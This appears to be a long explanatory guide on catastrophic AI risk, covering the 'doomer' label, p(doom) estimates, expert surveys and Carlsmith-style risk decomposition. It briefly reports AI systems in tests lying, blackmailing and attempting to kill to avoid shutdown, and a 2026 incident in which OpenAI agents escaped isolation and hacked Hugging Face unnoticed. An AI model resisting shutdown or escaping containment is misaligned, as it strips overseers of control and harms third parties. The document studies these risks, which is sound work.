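# What to do if you believe AI could cause a catastrophe: judging the risk, answering the charge of doomerism, and acting

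## What the worry is and what people mean by "doomer"

AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. Some of the field's leading scientists, and some of the companies' own executives, think such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Critics call this idea fantasy or advertising, and they call the people who believe it "doomers". The word was used in earlier arguments about oil and climate, and different people use it to mean quite different things.

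### The argument in one chain

Developers are trying to build AI systems more capable than people. They do not know how to make the goals of such systems reliable, and they are competing too hard to wait until they do. If all of this is true, sooner or later somebody will switch on a system that is more capable than its makers and works towards something they never intended.

The claim about goals needs the most explaining. An ordinary program does what its programmers wrote, and when it misbehaves an engineer can look for the faulty line. Developers of modern AI instead write a training procedure that adjusts a very large network to data until its behaviour looks right. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* compares the result to a grown organism. ControlAI campaigns for a ban, so it isn't neutral, but many worried people share its view that no reliable method exists for setting an AI's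 goals precisely or preventing dangerous behaviour. It points to tests in which AI systems lied, blackmailed and even tried to kill to avoid shutdown. These tests show that such behaviour can occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. ControlAI says today's systems lack the power and autonomy to do catastrophic harm in this way, but it fears that the danger grows with capability.

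The argument doesn't require a machine that hates people. The stock example is the "paperclip maximizer", which the journalist Jesse Singal mentions in his autumn 2026 guide for lay readers, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. This imaginary system's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is capable enough to use everything within reach, including people, to make them.

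A company that stops alone gives up its lead to its rivals, and governments likewise fear falling behind other countries. ControlAI argues that nobody can win this race, because whoever finishes first hands control to the AI. That argument depends entirely on the claim about goals, so someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem in time still has a reason to race.

Sceptics also attack the start of the chain. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. In a passage quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he objects that the doom side treats intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that real intelligent systems solve some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only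 by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 is smarter than its GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be smarter again, and that at some point the series will pass human level. His reply argues that AI will become more capable than people, but it leaves open how much more capable, and how fast a system could act if it had to run experiments as people do.

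### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement for experts to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The heads of three leading developers also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

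The Center for AI Safety kept the sentence short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared it. The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so its signatories may put the risk anywhere from 1% to 90% and may want anything from a bigger research budget to a ban. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. The May sentence asked for nothing so specific, which is probably part of the reason the heads of the companies could sign it. Their signatures also raised suspicion. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) asked the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

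So the signatures are good evidence that extinction from AI is a mainstream concern among experts, but they do little to establish how likely such an extinction is.

### Terms

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a civilisational scale. Extinction is the worst case. People might also survive but have no further say in their future.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, though some writers use a higher or lower threshold. ControlAI applies the word only to systems vastly more capable than any organisation or country. Singal includes systems that easily outthink people on a wide variety of tasks, and admits that the term has no precise definition. Two people can therefore disagree about when superintelligence will arrive even if they agree about how AI will develop.

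A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to extinction, or a comparably bad permanent outcome, from AI. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and it spread widely in 2023. A figure alone means little because people have different events, time spans and conditions in mind. For example, Anna might see a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 20% chance that catastrophe promptly follows if they do.

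- If a friend asks how dangerous superintelligence would be, she answers 20%.
- If he asks for the chance that superintelligence is built by 2050 and ends in catastrophe, she answers 12% (0.6 × 0.2).
- If he asks about extinction alone, and she thinks that half of the catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless, she answers 6%.

Anna's view was the same each time she answered, but a stranger who read the three figures in three newspapers would think they came from three different people.

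People worried about AI catastrophe make three different demands. A pause would temporarily halt frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable current systems. A ban would prohibit building superintelligence but could allow weaker systems. Pacing would deliberately slow progress without stopping it. Supporters of a pause need to explain what would end it, supporters of a ban need a test for which systems it covers, and supporters of pacing need to explain how to measure the pace.

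### From oil to climate to AI

The word "doomer" was in use online by the mid-2000s among people who worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins its permanent decline. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) is a first-hand account by a blogger who signed himself Doctor Doom. He had read on a website that oil would run short before anything could replace it, that farming would fail too and that billions would die. He fell into what he called "a black despair" and counted himself a doomer, or nearly one. He soon noticed two kinds of doomer, both certain that modern life would end. Fatalists thought nothing could be done, while "powerdowners" claimed to have a plan for winding down industrial civilisation, though he found it hard to distinguish from the disaster itself.

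Doctor Doom stopped being a doomer by checking the reasoning. For example, the website had dismissed the alternatives to oil one at a time, when the question was whether several of them together could replace it. His old companions now called him an optimist, though he preferred "realist".

Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many peak-oil writers already chafed at "the label of doomer", and that hundreds of readers had called him naive for suggesting that the outcome might be only unemployment and hardship. Outsiders found the subject funny, including Bull (2009), who shared a Toronto Star article about "the high priests of the doomer set" in *Meet The Doomers* and jokingly wondered whether to buy a boat.

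In 2018 users of the anonymous forum 4chan drew the doomer as a young man in dark clothes who has stopped trying. The word also took off in discussions of climate change that year. According to the environmental magazine Grist, Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, published a paper that July saying that society would soon collapse. By his own count, people downloaded it more than a million times in a year and a half. Critics called this "doomism" and thought it as dangerous as denial because it could lead people to resign themselves. Climate scientists objected more narrowly that he had exaggerated the evidence on Arctic ice and methane. In 2020 he made some corrections and added that he could not prove collapse was certain. Grist notes that people who share his outlook may call themselves realists.

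The word "doomer" changed meaning when people began using it in arguments about AI. Among climate activists, a doomer is someone who has given up on a problem that people can still do something about. But most of the people called doomers in arguments about AI campaign, lobby and change careers because they think the outcome is still open. Because the word still carries its older meaning, a listener may mistake a speaker's warning for despair.

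### Forecast, policy, mood, insult

When used as a forecast, "doomer" describes how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is. A hostile columnist in The Blaze (2026) wrote that doomers believe "AI is either definitely going to wipe out the human race" or unacceptably likely to do so. This use has no agreed threshold. Some people in the field reserve the word for estimates of about 80% and up, others apply it to anyone who finds a 5% risk worth worrying about, and others mean a circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

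"Doomer" can also mean someone who demands a particular policy. The same sentence in The Blaze continues with the conclusion that "we must halt — and no doubt reverse — AI research and development". Not everyone who worries about AI draws that conclusion. In October 2026 a reporter for Marketplace, the American business radio programme, attended a picnic in San Francisco for people worried about AI. Elliot Callender, who had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month, wanted a complete stop to advanced AI. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and legal liability, as for keepers of dangerous animals. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, hoped for better cybersecurity and international cooperation to slow the race.

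"Doomerism" can also mean a mood, which doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk and can change without any new facts about AI. Singal wrote in autumn 2026 that "Doomerism is in the air". In *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, the Japanese essayist yomoyomo (2026) describes how the mood took hold of Daniel Roher, who directed the documentary *The AI Doc*. Roher began interviewing AI safety researchers while his wife was pregnant, and their answers turned him into a complete "AI Doomer". He cheered up after she prodded him into talking to optimists.

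The use of "doomer" as an insult is the easiest to recognise. Marketplace said in October 2026 that the picnickers' habits sometimes get them "labelled as doomers, and it's usually not a compliment".

"Doomerism" is most useful as a name for the mistake of treating catastrophe as settled. This mistake rests on fatalism, the belief that no available action changes the outcome. People who aren't worried about AI can be fatalistic too. According to yomoyomo's account of *The AI Doc*, Dario Amodei, whose company was helping to drive AI development, told Roher that the train would not stop and would run over anyone who stood in front of it.

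### Whether to use the word at all

Some members of the AI safety community would rather drop the word "doomer". They argue that it turns a judgement, which should change with the evidence, into an identity. Once people are divided into doomers and non-doomers, they discuss each other instead of the arguments, and anyone who revises an estimate risks looking disloyal. Outsiders apply the label more often than insiders choose it, and many mean it as mockery. It is also too vague to be informative. The suggested alternative is to state the view itself, as in "people who put the risk above 80%" or "people who think the risk deserves attention". The writer Rob Bensinger has proposed a scale that runs from "AGI-wary" (roughly 2 to 20%) through "AGI-alarmed" (20 to 80%) to "AGI-grim" (above 80%). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human range of abilities.

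Still, people who argue about a political movement need a short name for it, and the alternatives to "doomer" also have faults. "AI safety" includes many researchers who don't want to halt AI development. "AI pessimist" also describes critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who has a low opinion of the industry but considers talk of extinction a distraction. Bensinger's scale is not widely used.

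Some people who worry about AI now use the vocabulary themselves. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, an episode of his show Doom Debates, Liron Shapira asks his guests "What's Your P(Doom)?" with a joking trademark sign attached. The columnist in The Blaze complains that adherents "proudly reclaim" the name. Dony Christie, who organised the picnic, isn't bothered by it and told Marketplace that he thinks of himself as a night watchman. Cheerful use makes the name somewhat less insulting but no more precise, so to find out what a self-described doomer believes, one still has to ask which event they have in mind, how likely they think it is, and what they want done.

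### How the worry reached the public

People in the San Francisco Bay Area had discussed all this for years before most voters heard of it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the isolation the company had planned for them, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and his warning went viral. Amodei then called for slower AI progress, and yomoyomo recounts that Altman, Hassabis and Musk promptly endorsed the call. OpenAI held back its latest model over safety concerns. By late autumn podcasters were discussing both a bill in Congress to ban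 superintelligence and whether to have children.

The backlash was just as public. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, saw a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wanted attention on data centres and AI weapons. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. These writers may be right about the companies' motives, but those motives don't determine whether the chain of argument holds. Someone who has met both the warnings and the mockery still has to decide whether the belief is reasonable and, if it is, what follows from it for one person.

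## Working out how worried to be

Nobody can look up the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a worried person has to estimate it from weak evidence. It helps to work in this order: name the event and the date, see what groups of forecasters think, break the claim into steps, distinguish the risk if nobody does anything more from the overall risk, and finish with a range. Anna, whose answers ranged from 6% to 20% depending on what her friend asked, is again the example.

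### The event and the date

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly in its text, but the summary at the top gave the period as "this decade", which shortened ten years to about four and made the claim far more alarming.

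The event needs to be defined with the same care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on power grids and supply chains. An estimate for extinction should therefore be lower than one for catastrophe in general, perhaps much lower. Anna decides to estimate the chance that AI causes either extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2050.

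### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The question sets no time limit. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. The median answer among 1,489 respondents was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5%.

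Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Nobody knows what the other nine tenths would have answered, but if their answers had averaged 2%, the mean for the whole group would be 3.6% instead of 18%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another complaint, that the way the 2023 survey framed the question itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of researchers that year gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and attributes its poor reputation to misunderstandings.

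The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, asks about something easier to define. Its question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but it leaves out a future in which people survive without any control. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers that its panel of AI experts submitted in May and June 2026:

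- If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.
- If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when they weren't asked to assume slow or rapid AI progress. The conditional figures are more useful to Anna because she can combine them with her own view of how fast AI is moving. If she thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, she gets 3% by 2050.

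Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a few years. In late 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

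In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster still gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters seem to doubt that a serious disaster would go on to end humanity.

### Insiders

People who have worked at the AI companies often give higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he named no date. The same article cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible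 loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

To compare Hubinger's figure with the panel's, Anna has to convert them to the same date. At a constant 10% per decade, the risk reaches about 22% by 2050 (1 − 0.9^2.4). The panel's experts gave 2% for an event that includes extinction and much else. So the gap is at least tenfold, and different wording can't explain it.

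### Why the groups disagree

The people in each group had some reason to join it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can easily imagine it changing the world for the worse. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the safety community. Researchers also have a reason to favor a lower estimate, since few people want to think their life's work may kill everyone.

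The selection is strongest among the insiders who give interviews. Irving's and Nanda's figures come from a video series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with the warnings. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are overrepresented. People who think the risk is negligible probably wouldn't join a safety team. Insiders see unreleased systems and hear what their colleagues say in private, so their alarm is some evidence of danger, but an average of their published figures wouldn't represent the views of these companies' staff.

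Superforecasters got their name by doing well on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble earlier events. Nobody has shown that their skill carries over to forecasting the effects of a new technology decades ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasting community leans towards worry, because many of its members spend time with people concerned about existential risk. The superforecasters' low estimate of 0.38% is hard to reconcile with that suspicion.

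More discussion doesn't seem to close the gap between worried people and sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. A large gap was unsurprising, since the organisers had chosen participants for their disagreement. But much of it came from general views of how the world works, which a few facts about AI don't change.

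Hanania concludes that an outsider would normally trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. Anna can still start from the surveys. Most of the groups' figures lie between a fraction of 1% and 10%, so if she arrives at 90% herself, she should be able to say what she knows that the groups don't.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to work out the probability of catastrophe is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the claim into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six happen by 2070. The last two columns of the table show how the result changes if someone disagrees with him about only the third and fifth steps.

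| Step | Carlsmith | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats people at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 10% | 80% |
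| Some systems in use do seek power, with very costly results | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **21%** |

Changing two assumptions changes the estimated risk by a factor of 64. The less worried person thinks engineers will probably learn to control AI and that people would stop a rogue system before it got far, while the more worried person doubts both. Neither view is eccentric, which largely explains how intelligent people can read the same arguments and reach such different estimates.

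In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Readers can revise the steps too. Someone who has watched AI progress since 2021 and now puts the first step at 95% gets 7.5% overall with the other steps unchanged. The calculation covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions, so anyone also worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus has to add that risk separately.

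### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages soon gives a small number, which can make an event seem less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won it.

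Estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can mislead in several ways. People tend to judge each step by how the world looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people have evidently failed to control them, and total failure becomes more likely. People are also reluctant to write down 99%. If someone who is nearly sure of each of ten steps gives each one 90% instead, the result is only 35%. A chain also covers a single route to catastrophe, so it misses any catastrophe that skips a step.

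However, people find detailed stories more believable than they should, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps works well to correct this. Silver's miss doesn't settle the matter either, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. It is sensible to use few steps, then estimate the chance of survival directly and check whether the two answers are consistent.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. They describe four ways in which humanity could come through:

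- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people.
- People can reliably detect and disable AI that would destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of 6.25% (0.5^4). At 10% each the risk is 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The philosophers think 90% is far too confident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They also consider a pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They give the resulting range of risk as 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75^4).

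Optimists who do this exercise have to explain what would prevent a disaster, not just call it far-fetched. Suppose Anna's brother is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful. To keep the risk under 5%, he also has to be more than 75% sure that, if it does, good goals or good oversight will save everyone. But Cappelen and colleagues are thinking of the next few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their 5% isn't comparable with an estimate for 2050. Their method also has the problem with long chains, since adding another way to survive can only lower the estimated risk.

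### The risk if nobody does anything more

A 5% forecast of catastrophe could mean that the forecaster thinks AI is fairly safe, or that they think it is very dangerous but expect governments to step in. A reader of Hanania's essay points out that optimistic forecasters may already be assuming that governments will restrict the technology. If so, their forecasts don't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

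*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction, for instance more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If business went on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If people adopted practical safeguards, only five remained above 10%.

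Anna can split her own figure in this way. Her 20% risk of catastrophe once somebody builds superintelligence is the average of two cases she thinks equally likely: 30% if nobody adds serious safeguards and 10% if somebody does. Multiplying each figure by her 60% chance that somebody builds it by 2050 gives 18% without the safeguards, 6% with them and 12% overall. She can give a friend the 12% figure to explain how worried she is, but she needs the other two to judge how much safeguards would help.

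### Whether such numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore figures like Anna's. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

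Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a forecaster's good track record doesn't justify trusting their judgement of AI risk. In their example, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good except that he never goes below 1%. If the true risk of some disaster is one in a million, the second overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he is worse. The rule also encourages caution, because a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and added that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

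Most of this is right, and it should make anyone suspicious of a p(doom) with a decimal point. But it counts against low figures as much as high ones, since nobody can check 0.38% any more than 10%, and "we can't know" is no reason to feel safe. The paper also limits its conclusion to public policy, where a government has to justify the burdens it imposes on other people. It accepts that forecasts may help private decision makers, who include somebody wondering whether to change jobs.

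Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe will act on some view of the risk whether or not she writes it down. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and that the only formal requirement is that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong, but writing down a probability lets other people find the mistakes.

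It also helps to forecast things that people can check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute has AI models predict smaller AI disasters as well as huge ones, on the theory that the small ones will reveal something about the large ones. The models put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

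### Doubtful assumptions

Other sceptics object to the argument for catastrophe itself. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that unfalsifiable ones resemble religious arguments. Nobody can directly test the claim that AI will kill everyone, but people can test several steps in the argument for it, including whether AI systems resist shutdown and whether safety training still works as they become more capable. So Khlaaf's objection is strongest against someone who won't name any observation that would lower their estimate of the risk.

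Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could wipe out humanity with a virus, because somebody would have to make the virus as well as design it. The steps must be done in the right order and at the right temperature, and one error ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough AI could trick a person into doing the work, and Nate Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. These replies show that the plan is possible, but not that it would be likely to work.

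Anna can account for Xing's point by lowering the probability of one of Carlsmith's steps. If she cuts the chance that rogue AI ends up disempowering humanity from 40% to 10%, the total falls from 5% to 1.3%. She shouldn't cut that chance to zero, because an AI might take control without any virus.

### Earlier apocalypses that didn't come

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. The first to win a mass following came after the First World War, when writers everywhere expected increasingly powerful weapons to end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilisation has survived, and the essay suggests that demand for such stories greatly exceeds supply, but it grants that each prediction should be judged on its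 own reasoning.

The usual reply is that people can only observe failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to observe one that came true. Survivors would find a perfect record of survival whether the danger had been small or large, so they can't conclude from it that the danger was small.

This reply has force, but people often apply it too broadly. Many of the failed predictions were about mass starvation, resource wars or the collapse of society, which plenty of people would have survived to see. Their failure is evidence that people predict disasters more often than disasters happen. Some philosophers also dispute the reply for predictions of extinction. If humanity had faced five dangers, each with a 50% chance of causing extinction, it would have had only about a 3% chance of surviving them all. On this view, humanity's survival suggests that the dangers were smaller.

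Even taken at face value, five predicted catastrophes that didn't happen are too few to establish that the sixth risk is negligible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, gives an event that has failed to occur in all five cases a one in seven chance of occurring in the next. Nobody should adopt 14% on that basis, because the five dangers differed greatly and nuclear war and global warming haven't gone away. But the record does give Anna a good reason not to be impressed merely because many people are frightened.

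### From a number to a range

Anna got her 12% by multiplying two guesses, 60% and 20%. To find her range, she asks how far she could move each guess without feeling silly. Her most hopeful guesses are 40% and 5%, which give 2%, and her gloomiest are 80% and 35%, which give 28%. She ends up with "somewhere between 2% and 28%, and about 10% if I have to choose".

When Anna has to choose, the way she averages makes a surprising difference. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined many forecasts by their geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, and got about 1.6%. The ordinary mean and the median were both higher. A critic objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to combine the risks in different possible worlds. Suppose Anna thinks the risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.1%. Her overall risk is then about 15%, because there's an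 even chance that she faces the 30% risk. The geometric mean gives about 1.7%. It can be a fair way to combine several people's opinions when one extreme answer would otherwise dominate, but it's a poor way for one person to average over her own uncertainty.

A wide range is often enough to act on. Another of Hanania's readers thinks the policy should be much the same at 2% as at 17%, and should aim to reduce the risk a great deal. That doesn't settle whether one person's effort is worth it at either figure, or whether the high end of a range like Anna's amounts to doomerism.

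An estimate of any size can be badly formed, most commonly because it is borrowed from friends. If Anna says 20% only because the people she admires say it, her estimate adds no evidence, and anyone who counts her as another worried voice is counting the same opinion twice. Estimates from language models can mislead in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an experiment that put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. The 10% in its title matches the median of the latest survey of researchers, but the models learned from what people write, so the agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

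An estimate that never changes is another bad sign. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Anna can guard against this by writing down what would halve or double her estimate and checking the list every few months.

Giving the same figure for every time span is also suspicious. If the risk is 10% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, then if we get through 2030 without a catastrophe, there is no risk for the rest of the century. Someone could believe that if they thought all the danger lay in the next few years. More often they have a feeling of about 10% and haven't noticed that the time span changed.

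## Telling realism from doomerism

When Anna tells her brother that the risk of catastrophe could be as high as 28%, he calls her a doomer. He might be making any of four complaints:

- Her belief is false.
- She is surer of it than the evidence allows.
- She offers nothing to do about it.
- Her alarm serves somebody's interests.

Because the same word covers all four complaints, people switch between them mid-argument. But each complaint needs its own evidence, and Anna could deserve one without deserving the others.

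### False, or too sure

To show that Anna is wrong, her brother has to refute a step in the argument. He could point to years of stalled AI progress, or to a method of setting an AI's goals that kept working as systems became more capable. Steven Pinker disputes a step when he objects to the doom side's idea of intelligence. Alexander responds partly by citing Pinker's record, saying that Pinker seems to have found further progress implausible at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019.

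Worried people have made bad predictions too. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The engineer was wrong. In November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI still couldn't build its own successor without human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

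Anna is harder to refute than he was, because she gave a probability rather than a date. Reaching 2050 without a catastrophe wouldn't prove her wrong, since she thought that was the most likely outcome. Her brother would do better to ask how she got her figure.

An overconfident person typically gives no range, can't name anything that would change their mind, or describes one possible future as if it had already happened. A high figure doesn't prove overconfidence, but it needs a lot of support. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways of surviving. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks the four are equally promising has to give each less than a 3% chance of working (the chance that all four fail is then 0.974^4, or about 0.9).

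The blogger Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains how a person might become that pessimistic. An AI's goals might have to hit a very precise target at the first attempt, companies might botch a safety method that could have worked, or people might solve the control problem and then make disastrous decisions about what to do with obedient AI. A reader can examine and dispute these reasons, unlike a feeling. The arithmetic is equally demanding for confident sceptics. To get the risk below one in a thousand, Anna's brother has to give each way of surviving a chance of about 82%.

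### Giving up at 3%, working at 90%

The complaint that someone offers nothing to do is about their conduct, so it can be fair or unfair whatever probability they give to catastrophe. Suppose one of Anna's colleagues puts the risk at 90% and spends his weekends lobbying for a treaty, while another puts it at 3% and tells everyone that nobody can stop technology. The complaint fits the second colleague, who has given up, but not the first, although he may be badly overconfident.

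The evidence for this complaint is what a person does and tells others to do. Fatalists name nobody who could act differently, and they discourage people who try. Amodei has spoken both fatalistically and not, and his estimate of the risk could have been the same each time. In *The AI Doc* he compared AI development to a train that would run over anyone in its way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

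### Whom the alarm serves

Critics of the AI companies say warnings of doom could be good for business in several ways. The simplest is advertising, because investors may pay more for a machine that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies form a partnership modelled on nuclear weapons monitoring. Some people in the industry called the proposal self-serving because Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Executive Brief's summary of Business Insider's reporting.

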